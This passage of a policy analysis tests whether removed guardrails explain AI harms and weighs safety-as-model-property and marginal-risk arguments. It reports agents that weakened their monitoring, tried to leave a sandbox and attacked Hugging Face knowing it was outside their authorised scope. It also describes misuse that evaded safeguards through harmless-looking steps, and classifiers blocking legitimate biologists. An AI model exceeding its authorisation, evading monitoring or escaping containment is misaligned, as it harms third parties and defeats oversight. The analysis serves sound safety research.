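| OpenAI's long-running model, internal use | Sandbox and some monitoring | None that OpenAI reported removing | Classifiers |
| OpenAI's two October cases | Monitoring, until the agents weakened it, and review by a second model | None that people had removed | Classifiers |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Safety training in the two production models | Cyber safeguards; isolation, because of an error | How much safety training the other two models had |
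| Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Safety training | Cyber safeguards; AISI had allowed internet access | Monitoring |
| Meta's incident | None confirmed | Isolation, because of an error | Safety training, classifiers and monitoring |
| Google's incident | None confirmed | Isolation, apparently because of an error | Safety training, classifiers and monitoring |

Only the OpenAI incidents in this table clearly pass the similar-conduct test. The Anthropic incidents support the weaker conclusion that safety training alone did not stop these models when other protections were missing.

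### The tests applied to the seven cases

Grok has two rows below because its hateful posts and its sexualised images had different causes.

| Case | Would the harm have happened with guardrails on? | Does removal produce it in a weaker model? | Does similar conduct occur with guardrails on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generators | Much less, if users could not have switched the filter off | Probably much less, in a model trained without sexual images | Some: researchers got explicit images from DALL-E 2 |
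| Open-weight chatbots | Often, because users can deceive guarded models | Yes for scam emails, less so for advanced hacking | Yes: spies used Claude with its guardrails on |
| Retrained GPT-4o | Almost never | Inconsistently: only two of 12 open-weight models, both very large, became misaligned in both runs | Almost never in the original model |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Probably not | Unknown | Unknown |
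| Grok's images, January 2026 | Much less in public | Yes: older open-weight generators make similar images | Yes, but milder images |
| ChatGPT and self-harm | Unknown | Unknown | Yes: safeguards can fail in long conversations |
| Claude Fable 5 | No reported harm, and the guardrails were on | Weaker models could produce what the bypass produced | Yes, a bypass, but with no reported harm |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Probably far less likely | Unknown | Yes, but without attacks on other companies |

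Removed guardrails best explain Grok's posts, where a change of instructions came just before the harm, and the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI tested several of the missing guardrails afterwards. They also seem to explain the two image cases well. But in one case nobody could have locked the guardrail on a home computer, and in the other xAI had probably never built it, so "missing" describes those guardrails better than "removed".

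Removed guardrails explain the harm least well in the case of uncensored chatbots, even though these are the plainest example of removal. Removing the refusals saves users the trouble of deceiving an ordinary model, but they can usually get what they want in other ways.

Retrained GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence because it can be compared with the original model. But it does little to support the idea that removed guardrails explain the harm, since the researchers left the refusals mostly in place.

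The only firm conclusion about ChatGPT is that its safeguards can fail without a change in the rules. A looser rule may still have made bad replies more common, but the similar-conduct test cannot measure differences in how often they occur.

Three of the five unknowns concern weaker models, and without those answers nobody can separate the effect of removing guardrails from the effect of a model's ability. Some of the answers would be easy to get. Researchers could give Grok's three instructions to a range of small open-weight models in an afternoon. METR reports that OpenAI launched agents on multiple models in July, so OpenAI may already have the data for the break-in. If some of those models were weaker, their records would show whether they also tried to leave the sandbox.

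### Is safety a property of the model?

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that a model's safety depends mostly on where and how people use it. Much of this debate assumes instead that a model is safe or unsafe in itself.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends a message that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The message may say only that a deadline is near and that the details are attached. That text isn't malicious, and the chatbot that writes it isn't given the attachment. A developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same argument about biological weapons, because most of the questions an attacker would ask are about ordinary biology.

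An attacker can therefore misuse a model without removing or bypassing any guardrail. A developer who tightens refusals to prevent this will block many innocent people and still miss some attackers.

Several of the cases fit this argument well, because in each one the model or classifier lacked a fact about the user. The spies who used Claude Code presented their attack as a defensive test and split it into small steps that looked harmless. Fable 5's classifiers blocked biologists with legitimate questions, and Hugging Face's defenders could not get help from hosted models because their requests looked like an attack.

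The paper makes an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material. It originally made another for sexual images of people who had not consented, but dropped it after a reader pointed out that a model has no way to verify whether the person pictured agreed. The paper still considers it reasonable for a model to refuse to make any nudes, but not to refuse to write any emails. This is why a strict filter was a sensible choice for an image generator but would be a poor one for a general chatbot.

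The argument is much weaker where the model had the facts it needed. Agents in the July test wrote that Hugging Face was outside their authorised scope and attacked it anyway, so they had not misjudged the context. Retrained GPT-4o differed from the original only in its weights, and only the retrained model turned hostile. Narayanan and Kapoor might accept this, since they were writing mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to accidents and reward hacking. They published it in early 2024, when chatbots mostly wrote text for people to use elsewhere. An agent that carries out a whole task has much more information about what its actions will do.

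Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that choosing between them takes judgement. The experiments on leaving dangerous biology out of the training data support this, because that protection stays with the model wherever it is used.

Engineers in other fields have long combined the two approaches. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that traditional safety engineers assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Work on the most capable AI models has concentrated on what a model might do in any setting, such as evading human control or explaining how to make a bomb. A company can assess a hosted model for a particular use, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, because it doesn't know what the uses will be.

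If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, much of the work of preventing harm falls to people who don't build or run the model. Email companies should scan for malicious links, and social networks should look for organised deception. Whoever hosts a model, open or closed, should watch for misuse and report it. This is easier than judging one request at a time, because an account may leave hundreds of requests to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor also want outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a developer that looks too hard may find a use it cannot prevent and would then have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

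### What a new model adds to existing tools

Narayanan and Kapoor also want people to judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, or the harm it makes possible beyond what existing models and other tools allow. They helped develop this standard with a large group of colleagues. In 2024 they reported that open-weight models added little risk in one area of hacking, the automatic discovery of software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images without consent.

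The judgement about images is still correct. Before 2022, faking nude photographs took skill and time, and "nudify" apps built on open-weight generators removed the need for both. The judgement about hacking is out of date because anyone can now download a model that hacks as well as GLM-5.3.

In the worked example, attackers who already have the weak model without guardrails succeed 1% of the time. If a developer publishes the strong model, they can remove its guardrails and succeed 20% of the time, so by this standard the release adds 19 percentage points. A second developer that then publishes an equally strong model adds almost nothing.

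Companies already reason this way. OpenAI published gpt-oss after finding that an altered copy was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that much weaker models could write the same attack code. These comparisons were relevant, but they also suited the companies that made them.

The standard has a weakness when progress comes in small steps. Suppose 19 releases in a row each raise attackers' success rate by two percentage points, from 2% to 40%. If attackers make an attempt half of the time, each release raises the chance of harm by one point and looks acceptable compared with the one before it, but together they raise it by 19 points. Regulators could avoid this by comparing every release with the tools available in a fixed year, but they would then hold the latest developer responsible for what earlier ones had already made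 possible.

Marginal risk is also a poor guide to behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI calls the July attack the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation. There was no existing tool to compare it with, so nearly all of that risk was new.

Under this standard, the developer has to act before it publishes the weights, because it cannot recall them afterwards. Independent testers should measure what existing tools can do, since a developer benefits from overstating their abilities to make its own model seem to add less risk. Once a harmful model is public, withholding a similar one achieves little, and hosting platforms, payment companies and the police can do more to limit the harm.

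### An ability that one careless act can release

Another argument is based on how easily guardrails can be removed. If a single careless act can release a dangerous ability, the ability is a danger even while the guardrails are working. People already think this way about industrial hazards. A family living beside a tank of poisonous gas with only one valve has reason to worry even while the valve is shut.

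In the worked example, suppose the strong model has its guardrails on 98% of the time and off for the other 2%, through mistakes or tests. The average chance of harm is about 0.8%, roughly double what it would be if the guardrails were always on, and half of it comes from the 2% of the time when they were off. The same lapses would also double the chance of harm from the weak model, but only from 0.02% to 0.04%, so carelessness adds far more risk when the model is more capable.

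Grok's posts fit the argument almost exactly, since xAI says a single accidental update caused them. Open-weight models fit it differently. People usually remove these models' guardrails deliberately, but one person can do it for everyone by posting an altered copy.

Removed guardrails explain the break-in at Hugging Face less clearly. Some guardrails were off, but staff also let a suspicious run continue, and the agents still had to get out of the sandbox. Developers use several guardrails so that harm requires several failures at once, as it did here. But the decision to run the test without the usual product safeguards accounted for more than one of those failures.

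Without some limit, the argument would count against every powerful technology, including the models that security teams use to repair software. How much an ability should worry us depends on how much damage it could do, how many people could release it and whether anyone could undo the release. xAI withdrew Grok's instructions the same day, but nobody can withdraw the altered copies of GLM-5.3.

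On this argument, developers bear the main responsibility, starting when they decide what to train a model to do and whether to publish its weights. For a hosted model, they should design the guardrails so that no one person, setting or software flaw can disable them all. OpenAI drew this lesson from the break-in, writing that each security aim needs several independent controls and that nobody should assume any one of them is fully robust.

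Governments can also act on this argument. The US Commerce Department did something like this when it restricted Fable 5 because of what a bypass might release, but it set no criteria in its letter for restoring the controls. Every capable model has some ability that a lapse could release, so a government that restricts models on these grounds has to say how dangerous the ability must be, and how easily it could be released, before it steps in.
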